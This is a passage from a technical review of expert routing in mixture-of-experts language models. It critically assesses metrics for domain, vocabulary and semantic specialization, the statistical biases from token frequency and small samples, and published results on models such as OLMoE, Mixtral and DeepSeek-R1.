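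The hypothesis is plausible, but comparing these two models can't test it. Jiang and colleagues do not say how they initialized Mixtral's experts, so even the premise is uncertain. The models also differ in other ways that could affect routing, including the number of experts (8 versus 64), how many each token uses, expert size and training data. Eight large experts might show little domain structure however they were initialized.

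A proper test would be to train two models that differ only in initialization and compare their lift on the same text. In their pretraining experiments, Muennighoff and colleagues compared the performance of upcycled models with that of models trained from scratch, and the models trained from scratch eventually did better. But a difference in performance doesn't necessarily mean a difference in routing.

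Some evidence also suggests that models built from dense ones can still have domain preferences. *Parameter-Efficient Sparsity Crafting from Dense to Mixture-of-Experts for Instruction Tuning* (2024) examines one such model, Camelidae-8×7B, on three datasets. In layer 15, expert 1 was noticeably more active on Magicoder, a coding dataset, and expert 6 on MetaMathQA, a mathematics dataset. However, experts 1, 2, 5 and 6 were highly active on all three datasets. Part of the apparent preference for code or mathematics is therefore high overall load, and the lifts would shrink if measured against each expert's own average.

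### The Mixtral analysis repeated on a newer model

Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 subsets of the Pile. They measured lift over the domain mix, $p(d\mid e)/p(d)$, in layers 4, 12 and 20. Most values were close to 1, but some experts had much higher values for GitHub or arXiv.

Lasy and colleagues base their argument on the shape of the whole lift distribution. If each of the Pile's subsets had a few dedicated experts, most expert-subset pairs would have a lift near 0, because most experts would receive almost none of that subset's tokens, and a few pairs would have a lift many times higher than 1. They found a single cluster around 1 instead, which they take as evidence that experts don't correspond to the subsets. They acknowledge that experts might still specialize in domains that cut across those subsets.

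The evidence is good against a clean division of the layer by subset. It is weaker against a handful of specialists among many generalists. For any one domain, the average lift across experts, weighted by load, is always exactly 1:

$$\sum_e p(e)\,\frac{p(e\mid d)}{p(e)} = \sum_e p(e\mid d) = 1$$

A cluster centred on 1 is therefore unsurprising, and only the spread is informative. A layer with 32 experts, scored on 16 subsets, has 512 expert-subset pairs, so ten experts that each specialize in one subset would make up about 2% of the pairs. They would barely show in a density plot, yet they might be the experts an auditor wants to find. This may be why OLMoE's most extreme experts and gpt-oss-20b's typical ones leave such different impressions, though the models themselves could also differ.

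### Comparing whole domains

Another approach compares the sets of experts that two domains use. The simplest version lists the $K$ experts with the highest reach for each domain and counts how many appear on both lists.

Chen and colleagues build such lists for languages. In each layer, they take the experts used most often for a language, then look at how each expert's routing frequency is distributed across languages. If one language dominates, they class the expert as exclusive to that language, and otherwise as shared. Without this second step, an expert used often for every language could be mistaken for a Swahili expert. They calculate the frequencies separately within each language, so a language with more tokens has no advantage.

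List overlap ignores how large the differences are. In pattern D, the most-used expert is expert 1 for code and one of the other three for prose. With lists of length one, the overlap is therefore zero, the same as in pattern A, where the separation is complete.

Overlap also needs a null baseline. Two random lists of 8 experts drawn from 128 share 0.5 experts on average, an overlap of about 6%. Under pattern C all the experts are tied, so in a real sample, noise would determine which ones made each list. The lists would then overlap very little, and the router would appear to send different domains to different experts even though it favors none.

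Cosine similarity uses the whole routing distribution. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over experts, it is

$$\cos(p,q) = \frac{\sum_e p(e)\,q(e)}{\sqrt{\sum_e p(e)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_e q(e)^2}}$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no expert in common. In the DBES benchmark, Wang, Lu and colleagues stack a domain's routing distributions from all layers into one matrix, $P^{(A)}$ for domain $A$, and define Domain Isolation as one minus the average similarity to the other domains:

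$$S_{\text{iso}}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\cos\big(P^{(A)},P^{(B)}\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of domains. In the worked example, isolation is 1 for pattern A, 0 for B and C, and 0.21 for D. Isolation thus separates A from B, which distance from uniform use could not do, but it still credits D with some domain structure.

The published scores for five models are below, with the mean of all nine data partitions calculated from them.

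| Model | Medical (development set) | Law | Humanity's Last Exam | Mean of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Every model's isolation is lowest on Humanity's Last Exam. Wang, Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the metric works, which seems reasonable because the exam's questions cover many subjects and should resemble the other partitions more than legal text does.

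The medical scores are probably too low. If $N$ counts partitions, each of the two MedQA partitions is compared with eight others, including the other MedQA partition. If the two use the experts in the same way, that comparison contributes a similarity of 1 to the average. Leaving it out would raise Qwen3-30B-Instruct's medical isolation from 0.57 to about 0.65, slightly above its published score for law.

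Experts that are busy on all text have a larger effect. Suppose pattern A gains a fifth expert that takes half of the tokens from both domains, while the original four divide the rest as before. The distributions become

$$\text{code: } (0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.5) \qquad \text{prose: } (0,\ 0,\ 0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.5)$$

The products sum to 0.25 and the squares of each distribution sum to 0.375, so the similarity is 0.67 and isolation drops from 1 to 0.33. Half of the tokens still follow a perfect division by domain, but isolation falls by more than half because cosine similarity multiplies shares, which gives large shares extra weight. Mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0.5, in proportion to the tokens that the division still covers.

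Evenly spread use has a similar effect. Write each domain's distribution as the uniform share $1/E$ plus a deviation for each expert. If two domains have unrelated deviations of the same size, with squares that sum to $\delta^2$, then the similarity is

$$\cos(p,q) = \frac{1/E}{1/E+\delta^2} = \frac{1}{1+E\,\delta^2}$$

Small deviations give a similarity near 1 even when the two domains' most-used experts are completely unrelated. DeepSeek-R1's low isolation might therefore mean that its domains share their most-used experts, or that each domain has different ones but uses them only slightly more than the rest. For the same reason, isolation tends to rise with concentration, so Qwen's high scores on Domain Isolation and Routing Specialization are not independent pieces of evidence.

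Wang, Lu and colleagues report that the two scores align closely. This holds across model families, but not between the two versions of Qwen3-30B, where the Thinking version has higher mean Routing Specialization but lower mean isolation. On one of the code partitions, specialization rises from 0.44 to 0.64 while isolation falls from 0.54 to 0.41. The most likely explanation is that the extra concentration is in routing to experts that several domains share. Long reasoning traces might cause this if the model uses much the same phrases to reason about a legal clause as about a failing program.

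## Vocabulary specialization, and telling words from meaning

Pattern D looks like domain specialization, but its router responds only to token types. Researchers check whether a real router behaves this way by counting how often it sends each token type to each expert.

Muennighoff and colleagues did this for OLMoE in 2024. They define the vocabulary specialization of expert $E_i$ for token type $x$ as

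$$\text{Vocabulary specialization}(E_i, x) = \frac{N^{(k)}_{x,E_i}}{N_x}$$

where $N^{(k)}_{x,E_i}$ is the number of occurrences of $x$ that have $E_i$ among their $k$ highest-scoring experts, and $N_x$ is the number of occurrences in total. If expert 5 is among the top $k$ for 80 of 100 commas, it scores 80% for the comma. The paper's wording could also mean that $N_x$ counts every assignment, but with $k=8$ that would cap the score at 12.5%, and the paper's plots show scores near 100%.

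OLMoE always runs eight experts per token, but an analyst can set $k=1$ in the formula to count only the router's top-ranked expert. Random routing would then score 1.6%, compared with 12.5% for $k=8$. The choice of $k$ also changes what a high score means, because a token type's scores across the layer sum to 100% with $k=1$ and 800% with $k=8$. Only one expert can score close to 100% in the first case, while eight experts can each receive every occurrence in the second.

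The token type $x$ can be the current token, the actual next token, or the model's predicted next token. The chance level is the same for all three. The router has no access to the actual next token, so its choices can correlate with that token only to the extent that the text so far makes it predictable.

For any token type, the plain average of this score across the 64 experts is $k/64$ whatever the router does, because the scores sum to $k$. The layer averages that Muennighoff and colleagues plot do vary, so they must give extra weight to the token types that each expert receives.

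### What OLMoE's experts receive

Muennighoff and colleagues examined layer 7 most closely, using $k=1$ and a random 0.5% of the validation text from C4. They excluded token types that appeared fewer than 10 times, but a score of 100% may still be based on only ten occurrences, and small counts inflate the highest scores.

| Expert in layer 7 | Some of its highest-scoring input tokens |
|---|---|
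| 7 | Jesus (98%), God (90%), pray (81%), Quran (80%) |
| 37 | Sunday, Christmas, Olympic, Championship (100% each) |
| 43 | Armenian (100%), Iraq (95%), Lebanon (90%), Singapore (88%) |
| 3 | brother (91%), daughter (78%), husband (70%) |
| 23 | Therefore (55%), So (46%), But (38%) |

The themes are easy to recognise and cover religion, days and events, places, family, and connecting words. Expert 27 had the highest average, about 90%, and received many non-alphabetic tokens, such as Cyrillic and Devanagari letters. Mixtral showed weaker vocabulary specialization than OLMoE.

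Some of these lists help explain the domain results. Expert 3, the family expert, is among the three most active experts in layer 7 on text from books. Expert 4 is active on both GitHub and arXiv. Muennighoff and colleagues describe it as a specialist in measurements, citing "sq", "YR" and "GHz", but that label is less convincing because the expert's list also includes "Main", "reversal" and "tomb". They conclude that domain and vocabulary specialization are closely linked, since each domain has its own distribution of words.

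How much domain preference remains once the words are held fixed? The conditional mutual information between expert and domain, given the token type, measures this:

$$I(e;d\mid v) = \sum_v p(v)\sum_{e,d} p(e,d\mid v)\ln\frac{p(e,d\mid v)}{p(e\mid v)\,p(d\mid v)}$$

Conditional mutual information given token type compares commas in code with commas in prose, brackets in code with brackets in prose, and so on, then averages over token types. In pattern D it is 0, although the ordinary mutual information is 0.09 bits. In pattern A it is 0.91 bits, compared with 1 bit of ordinary mutual information. The test needs many occurrences of each token type in each domain, and its result can still reflect features of the context other than topic.

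### An exclusive word and an exclusive expert

"This word always goes to this expert" and "this expert handles only this word" differ in the same way as reach and composition do for domains. Vocabulary specialization is the reach of an expert on a token type. For $k=1$, the matching composition is

$$p(v\mid e) = \text{vocabulary specialization}(e,v)\times\frac{p(v)}{p(e)}$$

In pattern D, expert 2 receives only words, so its composition is 100% words, but it receives only a third of all words, so its vocabulary specialization for words is 33%. If experts 1 and 2 were merged, the combined expert would receive all 500 punctuation tokens, and its vocabulary specialization for punctuation would be 100%. It would also receive 500 words, so its composition would be only half punctuation.

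The gap is much larger in a real model, because most words are rare. Suppose "Sunday" makes up 1 in 10,000 tokens and always goes to expert 37, which receives an average load of 1/64 of all tokens. "Sunday" supplies only 0.64% of that expert's tokens. If "the" makes up 5% of all tokens and the router spreads it evenly, it supplies 5% of the same expert's tokens but scores only 1.6%. A list of an expert's highest-scoring words can therefore omit most of the tokens it processes. A single token type could account for all of an expert's tokens at average load only if it made up at least 1.6% of all text.

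### The word that comes next

Vocabulary specialization was higher in OLMoE's later layers, and those layers followed the predicted next token more closely than the input token. Muennighoff and colleagues think this is natural, because the model is less certain of its prediction in early layers. Because of this shift, a list of input tokens is a poorer guide to an expert's specialization in later layers.

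Input tokens and predictions are hard to separate, however, because the input token helps determine the prediction. Expert 58 in layer 7 receives opening brackets, and its top predicted tokens include "such", "see", "which" and "including", all words that often come straight after an opening bracket. An expert that responded only to the bracket would produce much the same list. Separating the two requires text in which the same input token appears in different contexts.

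### Does routing follow the word or its meaning?

Muennighoff and colleagues' lists are consistent with routing by word or by meaning. "Sunday" means nearly the same thing wherever it appears, so a router that looked up words in a fixed table and a router that responded to meaning could each send it to the same expert every time.

According to Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, the 2024 analysis of OpenMoE described specialization as independent of context. In this view, routing works like a fixed table, sending a token to the same experts whatever text surrounds it.

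A study of grammar later that year found a broader pattern but could not settle the question. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, ran 5,000 English sentences through six models and labelled every token with its word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For each part of speech and layer, they calculated the share of tokens handled by the $k$ busiest experts. They also trained a small neural network to predict a token's part of speech from only the experts chosen for it in each layer.

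| Model | Share handled by the busiest experts | Share under even use | Mean divergence from the corpus | Accuracy of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 51.9% | 25.0% | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 50.2% | 25.0% | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 48.5% | 12.5% | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 43.6% | 9.4% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 38.9% | 6.7% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| OLMoE | 48.8% | 12.5% | 0.53 | 0.75 |

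As with domains, the comparison with even use also measures load imbalance. The divergence column avoids this by comparing each expert's mix of parts of speech with the mix in the whole corpus. OLMoE ranks narrowly first by its excess over even use, but fourth by divergence and last by accuracy.

Antoine and colleagues conclude that routers capture syntactic information. But guessing each word form's most common part of speech, without any routing data, was 91% accurate, higher than the result for any of the six models. Even if a router only looked up words, its choices would identify many of them, and therefore their parts of speech. Randomly splitting the data makes this easier, because the same word can appear in both the training and test sets. A stronger test would use words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb, and check whether a word's route changes with its part of speech.

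Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick changed the context around the word "apple" in a test on gpt-oss-20b, and the overlap in experts between contexts fell with depth. They saw the same effect in deeper layers when they put a six-token sentence in an everyday and a medical context. They argue that OpenMoE's result came from insufficient training. That is possible, but OpenMoE and gpt-oss-20b also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

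The "apple" test rules out a fixed table for that word in that model. It doesn't show that the router responds to meaning, because any change in context might alter the route, even one that doesn't change the word's meaning.

### Changing the sense and changing the word

A better experiment compares contexts that change a word's meaning with contexts that don't. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, did this with 1,000 sentence pairs from Words-in-Context, a dataset in which both sentences in a pair contain the same target word, used in either the same sense or different senses. They asked the model to define the word as used in the sentence, then supplied a fixed opening for its reasoning that ended with the target word. The word and the phrase just before it were identical within each pair, so any difference in routing had to come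 from the earlier sentence.

They counted the experts that the two cases had in common and corrected the count for chance:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}}$$

Two random sets of $k$ experts out of $E$ share $k^2/E$ experts on average. The average is 0.5 for Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8 experts, and 0.25 for DeepSeek-R1, which uses 8 of 256. Overlap can be rescaled linearly so that 0 means chance overlap and 1 means identical sets. On this scale, one shared expert in Mixtral scores 0.33, and four in DeepSeek-R1 score 0.48.

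In DeepSeek-R1, Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B, overlap was lower when the senses differed. The difference, averaged over layers, was statistically significant in each model ($p<0.001$). It grew in the middle layers and was larger in larger models. With 1,000 pairs, however, even a small difference can be significant, and the main results show the size of the difference only as curves over the layers.

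This is the best evidence here that routing depends on more than the word. It is weaker evidence that routing depends on meaning, because two sentences that use "bank" in the same sense are also more likely to share a topic. Matching the sentence pairs for topic and for overlap in their other words would be a useful further control.

The claim about scale is the least secure. It rests on three models from two families, and Olson and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1's training or its larger number of experts could explain its wider gap. A small change in router scores can alter a choice of 8 experts from 256 but leave a choice of 2 from 8 unchanged, so DeepSeek-R1's router could look more sensitive to meaning even if the hidden states had changed by the same amount.

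The later version of the work, *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, adds the reverse experiment, which keeps the context fixed and replaces the target word with one that is similar or dissimilar in meaning. This tests whether routing groups different words by meaning, which changing the sense of one word can't test. The substitution experiment also has a different weakness. Similar words tend to have similar vectors before the first layer, so greater overlap for similar substitutes in early layers can occur without any use of context.

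### Why different tokens can share an expert

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's bound on router scores, Proposition 1 in their paper, helps explain how a router can appear to follow words in one layer and context in another. Take two hidden states $x_i$ and $x_j$, and let $\Pi$ be the projection that keeps only the main directions along which hidden states in the data vary. Because the router is linear, the difference between the two tokens' scores splits into two parts:

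$$W_r(x_i-x_j) = W_r\Pi(x_i-x_j) + W_r(I-\Pi)(x_i-x_j)$$

Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so the triangle inequality gives

$$\|W_rx_i-W_rx_j\| \le \|W_r\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(x_i-x_j)\| + \|W_r(I-\Pi)(x_i-x_j)\|$$

The factor $\|W_r\Pi\|$ is the most the router can stretch a difference along the main directions. The last term covers everything outside those directions and is small when they hold most of the variation. In that case, two tokens that are close along the main directions must get similar scores.

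Tokens with similar scores usually get the same experts, but not always. If the bound on how much any score can differ between the two tokens is $B$, the chosen set is certain to be the same only when, for one of them, the lowest chosen score exceeds the highest rejected score by more than $2B$. When those two scores are nearly tied, a tiny difference can swap one expert for another.

The bound still allows tokens with very different hidden states to get the same router scores. Suppose hidden states have three entries and a router with two experts uses the first two as its scores. The states $(2,1,0)$ and $(2,1,9)$ are very different, but both get scores of 2 and 1. Real hidden states have many more entries than a layer has experts, so there are always directions in which a hidden state can change without affecting the scores, and load balancing can add more of them.

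Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared the hidden states and router scores of all pairs of tokens in 16 passages of web text, using the middle layers of five models. Pairs with similar hidden states had similar router scores. Among pairs with very different hidden states, some had similar scores and others did not, so plots of the two similarities were triangular.

Whether routing follows the word or its meaning varies with depth within the same model. In the first layers, a hidden state is still close to its token's embedding, so routing mostly follows the word. As attention mixes in context, routing can follow sense, topic, grammar or the predicted next token, depending on which dominates the directions in the hidden state that the router uses.

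This is also one reason an expert's tokens don't reveal its function. The expert receives the whole hidden state, including the parts that the router ignored. In the three-entry example, an expert could use the third entry to compute completely different outputs for the two tokens. A list of religious words therefore shows only that the router sends those words to the same expert.

### From token types to features

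Some researchers now replace token types with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a type of phrase. If the autoencoder reads the same vectors as the router, then

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j \qquad\text{and so}\qquad W_rx \approx W_rb + \sum_j a_j\,W_rd_j$$

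where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $a_j$ is its strength on this token, and $b$ is a constant. Each feature adds a fixed amount, per unit of strength, to each expert's score.

Lasy and colleagues found that features predict routing much better than token statistics do. They generated a plain-English description of each expert and measured how accurately a language model could use it to predict when the router would select that expert. In gpt-oss-20b, descriptions based on features scored 0.49, while descriptions based on which tokens reach which experts scored 0.30. Much of the routing therefore depends on information that token counts don't capture. Not all of this information is about meaning, because a feature can also respond to a single word or a punctuation mark.

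Lasy and colleagues also suggest that one expert might serve unrelated features because features that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. If so, a mixed list of tokens may reflect several separate functions.

Olson and colleagues looked for specialization in reasoning using autoencoder features. They ran DeepSeek-R1 in a simulated laboratory, collected about 200,000 tokens and trained the autoencoder on layer 7. One feature was active on "Wait", "probably", "attempt" and "fail", which they interpret as uncertainty about the current strategy. In a sample of ten tokens where it was active, experts 133 and 136 were each among the five most used for eight. Olson and colleagues conclude that experts specialize by thought process. This conclusion is premature without a comparison with the experts' overall load, because these experts could simply be used heavily on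 all tokens. The ten tokens also include "3" and "output", and expert 138, which appears for six of them, has "reactor" as its own top token.

*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* (ICML 2026) introduces the Semantic Specialization Index, which uses features from sparse autoencoders to measure how far experts specialize in meaning. The index did not rise consistently during training or keep increasing as models improved, and the paper suggests there may be an optimal amount of specialization. The index depends on the autoencoder's dictionary, so if many features stand for single words, a high score could reflect specialization in vocabulary rather than meaning.

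## Token frequency and small samples

A list of the tokens that reach an expert depends on both how common those tokens are and how the router assigns them. Common words fill much of the list, rare words get extreme scores by chance because they appear so few times, and a domain that uses certain words unusually often can seem to have its own expert.

### Common words and the base rate

*CRAFT* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a paper about running mixture-of-experts models efficiently, attributes uneven expert loads to the Zipfian distribution of natural text, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare. An expert that received a random sample of English would have "the", "of" and the comma among its most frequent tokens, and so would most experts with real preferences.

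The busiest experts are the extreme case. Zhao and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on German documents and found an expert in layer 51 with more than 27 times the average load. The model sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so an average expert processes 3.1% of tokens and this one processes at least 84%. Its most frequent tokens can therefore hardly differ from those of German text in general.

The correction for token frequency is to divide a token type's share of the expert's input by its base rate, which is its share of all the layer's input. This ratio is the same lift used to measure domain affinity.

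Skipping this step can make token lists look less informative than they are. Lasy and colleagues tested a lookup that stored the 100 tokens most often routed to each expert. It predicted that the router had chosen an expert whenever one of a passage's highlighted tokens was on that expert's list. The lookup's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.30 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.34 on OLMoE, compared with 0.26 for always predicting "yes". But the lookup ranks tokens by raw count, so common words probably fill much of every expert's list. Ranking by lift might work better.

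Another of their tests avoids the problem by starting from the token and predicting the experts that most often received it. This method scored 0.56 in layer 11 of OLMoE, where a predictor using autoencoder features scored 0.74. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the scores were 0.30 and 0.73. Token identity therefore predicts much of the routing in the OLMoE layer but far less in the gpt-oss-20b layer.

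### Ten occurrences and 64 experts

Dividing by the base rate moves rare tokens up the list, and their ratios depend on very few occurrences. Suppose a token type occurs ten times and the router picks one of 64 experts at random each time. Any particular expert receives 1.6% of the occurrences on average. But someone looking for "the token's expert" will choose whichever expert received it most often. The probability that all ten occurrences go to different experts is

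$$\prod_{i=0}^{9}\left(1-\frac{i}{64}\right)\approx 0.48$$

and in that case the best expert scores 10%. Otherwise some expert receives at least two occurrences and scores at least 20%. On average the best expert scores about 15%, nearly ten times the chance rate, although the router has no preference at all.

| Occurrences | Average score of the best expert under random routing |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5% |
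| 100 | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.6% |

Searching through many token types makes this worse. If 10,000 types each occur ten times, about seven of them would have a best score of 40% or more from random routing alone.

The OLMoE word lists included only tokens that occurred at least ten times. Random routing almost never produces a score of 100% on ten occurrences, so the preferences in those lists are real. Their strength is less certain, because a router that sends a token to one expert 80% of the time would still score 100% in about one in nine samples of ten. Ten uses of "Lebanon" might also come from a single news story, where the contexts are similar, and would then be weaker evidence than ten independent uses.

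Small counts could explain a result in *MoEUT* (2024), which analyses a transformer whose layers can share experts. For each token type, the paper counts the distinct experts used across all layers, then calculates the proportion that each layer uses. This proportion is close to 1 in several layers for the most frequent tokens and lower for rarer ones, so rare tokens seem to have more layer-specific experts.

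Random routing would produce the same trend. If a token type occurs $n$ times, and each of $L$ layers picks one of $E$ shared experts at random each time, the expected proportion is roughly

$$\frac{1-(1-1/E)^n}{1-(1-1/E)^{nL}}$$

With 100 experts and ten layers, this is about 10% for a token seen once and almost 100% for a token seen 1,000 times. A fair comparison would use the same number of occurrences of every token type, discarding the extra occurrences of common ones.

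### Entropy comes out too low, mutual information too high

A small sample misses some of the experts that the router uses only occasionally, so the routing distribution looks more concentrated than it is. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that entropy calculated from observed shares is too low on average. The function $-p\ln p$ is concave, and for a concave function the average over noisy estimates of $p$ is lower than the value at the true $p$ (Jensen's inequality). With $K$ possible outcomes and $N$ independent observations, the shortfall is about

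$$\frac{K-1}{2N}\ \text{nats}$$

The standard Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back. It uses the number of outcomes seen at least once, since the true number may be unknown (*Neural Joint Entropy Estimation*, 2020).

With 1,000 occurrences spread evenly over 64 experts, the entropy estimate is about 0.03 nats too low, and the correction removes nearly all of that error. With ten occurrences, the correction is far too small. The true entropy is 4.16 nats, but an estimate from ten observations can't exceed $\ln 10$, or 2.30. The average estimate is 2.21, and the correction raises it only to about 2.62.

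More elaborate estimators are designed to account for outcomes missing from the sample. The coverage-adjusted estimator, described in *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013), estimates the total probability of the outcomes already seen. According to *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024), it did best in an earlier comparison of estimators, and a newer method from the same group is even less biased.

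The bias in mutual information runs the other way. Mutual information between expert and domain can be written as

$$I(e;d) = H(e) + H(d) - H(e,d)$$

The joint distribution has the most cells, so its entropy has the largest shortfall, and subtracting it pushes the result up. For $E$ experts and $D$ domains, the three biases combine to

$$\frac{(E-1)(D-1)}{2N}$$

With 64 experts, nine domains and 1,000 assignments, the estimated mutual information between expert and domain averages about 0.25 nats even if the router ignores the domain. With a million assignments, the average falls to about 0.00025 nats. *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* (2023) calculates mutual information from a table of experts and classes for each batch, so a small batch would inflate its scores.

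To build a shuffled baseline, the analyst keeps the routing data fixed, randomly reassigns the domain labels, recalculates the mutual information, and repeats this many times. The average of the shuffled scores estimates the bias without a formula, and their spread shows how high a score can get by chance. Shuffling the labels of whole documents is better than shuffling those of single tokens, because neighbouring tokens share a context and tend to have similar routes. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) uses a sentence-level version to test whether experts are associated with linguistic categories. A significant result in such a test shows only that some association exists. Subtracting the shuffled average from the original score gives an estimate of its size.

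### Domains with different words

More text reduces the noise, but it doesn't correct for differences in the tokens that domains use. *OpenMoE* (2024) reports a real case that resembles pattern D in the worked example. For most code and mathematics data, the router chose expert 21 disproportionately often. This would usually suggest a specialist in technical text, but the router also chose expert 21 especially often for "=" and the newline, which are more frequent in code and mathematics. If routing in OpenMoE were fully independent of context, a domain could affect routing only through its mix of tokens.

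Conditional mutual information, $I(e;d\mid v)$, corrects for this by holding the token type fixed, which brings pattern D's 0.09 bits down to zero. It can also reveal differences that the totals miss. Suppose a router sends commas to expert 1 and words to expert 2 in code, but does the reverse in prose. If both domains are half commas and half words, ordinary mutual information is zero because each expert has the same load in both domains, while conditional mutual information is 1 bit. *DuoMI* (2026) uses the conditional measure in looped transformers, which apply the same layers over several rounds, because total expert use could be identical in two rounds even if every token changed experts. It calculates the mutual information between round and expert for each token in its context, which equals the average fraction of a token's experts that are replaced in the second round.

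Conditioning on token type increases the small-sample bias. If a million tokens are spread evenly over 1,000 token types, each type has only 1,000 occurrences. With 64 experts and two domains, the upward bias is then about 0.03 nats, the same as for an unconditioned sample of 1,000 tokens. The matching baseline shuffles domain labels within each token type, which preserves each domain's mix of words.

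Alternatively, the analyst can match the domains on token types before comparing them, either by keeping only the types that occur in every domain or by reweighting the tokens so that each type has the same share in every domain.

Zhou and colleagues kept only shared token types, but they compared neurons rather than routing. For each domain, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to the layer's output, then measured how much this set overlapped with the set from other text in the same domain and with the sets from other domains. In OLMoE, the same-domain overlap was 74% and the cross-domain overlap was 24%. When only shared tokens were counted, these rose to 86% and 48%, so the gap shrank from 51 to 37 percentage points. Across six models, 74% to 91% of the gap remained.

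Words therefore explain part of the domain structure among neurons, but not most of it. However, this result covers only a narrow range of tokens. The domains included code and Chinese, and only 6 to 11 token types appeared in every text group, making up 9% to 16% of the text. The result is also indirect evidence about experts, although the importance measure depends partly on routing.

### Is vocabulary part of the domain?

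A good objection to all of these corrections is that they may remove useful specialization from the score. Frequent brackets are part of what distinguishes code from prose, so routing brackets to their own expert may be a useful way to handle code. A score that holds token type fixed doesn't count that specialization.

The matched column of the worked example uses tokens reweighted so that punctuation makes up 25% of each domain.

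| Pattern | Mutual information, bits | With token type held fixed | After matching the word mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| D | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on token type subtracts 0.09 bits from both patterns, because a token's type already provides 0.09 bits of information about its domain and conditional mutual information excludes that information. In pattern D, this removes a side effect of sorting punctuation. But the router in pattern A sorts perfectly by domain regardless of the word, so the same subtraction removes real domain separation. Reweighting gives the right answer for both patterns.

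Reweighting can't help with words that occur in only one domain, because there is no second domain in which to compare their routing. When the domains are Arabic and English, this applies to nearly the whole vocabulary. The choice of score also depends on the purpose. The uncorrected score is the one to use for predicting which experts a batch of code will load, since the model has to process the brackets too, while a claim that the router responds to code as a subject needs the corrected score.

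### The Specialization Score

Herbst and colleagues use a score that accounts for both base rates and small samples. This score is their main quantitative evidence that experts are fine-grained task specialists.

The score compares groups of tokens, which come from the model itself. The output embedding matrix has one vector for each token type, which the model uses to score that token as a continuation. Herbst and colleagues sort these vectors into $K$ groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby vectors in the same cluster. They repeat this for $K$ = 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000. For expert $i$, the share of cluster $c$ is

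$$P_i(c) = \sum_{v\,\in\,c} f_i(v)$$

where $f_i(v)$ is the relative frequency of token type $v$ for that expert. The routing score counts the tokens received and the functional score those promoted, which the researchers find by multiplying the expert's output vector by the output embeddings (a method called the logit lens). They rely mainly on the routing score in early layers, where the logit lens is noisy.

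The base rate $Q$ is the average of these distributions over the layer's $E$ experts, and the score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from it, in bits:

$$Q(c) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{j} P_j(c) \qquad\qquad S_i = \text{JSD}(P_i, Q)$$

To allow for sampling noise, Herbst and colleagues simulate a random expert. If the real expert processed $n_i$ tokens, they draw $n_i$ tokens at random from $Q$ and calculate the score of that sample. The average over such draws is the baseline, which they subtract from $S_i$. For large samples it is roughly

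$$\frac{K-1}{8\,n_i\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

In a run of about a million tokens, an OLMoE expert with average load receives 125,000. Its baseline is about 0.007 with 5,000 clusters and practically zero with 10. An expert with a tenth of the average load would have a baseline ten times as high, so each expert needs its own baseline.

Two details weaken these controls. The base rate counts every expert equally, so if loads are uneven, $Q$ differs from the layer's actual mix of tokens, and an expert that received a random sample of the text would still score above 0. The random draws are also independent, but the tokens that a single output promotes are not, because tokens with similar output embeddings get similar scores from the logit lens. The clusters group tokens by those same embeddings, so a few outputs can fill one cluster, and the baseline probably understates the noise in the functional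 score.

### Results for OLMoE

Routing scores in OLMoE peak twice across the layers, first early and then more strongly in the middle. Functional scores rise sharply in the late layers, where they are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with broader clusters. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the late experts mostly perform narrow tasks, because these experts score highly only with thousands of clusters, whereas broad domain specialists would already score highly with 10.

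They also give the scores of three experts: the one that closes LaTeX brackets (layer 15), one that completes terms from role-playing games (layer 14), and the one that receives fragments of names (layer 9).

| Clusters | Brackets, routing | Brackets, functional | Games, routing | Games, functional | Names, routing | Names, functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.106 | 0.112 | 0.033 |
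| 50 | 0.026 | 0.111 | 0.054 | 0.146 | 0.122 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.060 | 0.156 | 0.165 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.294 | 0.097 | 0.332 | 0.186 | 0.091 |
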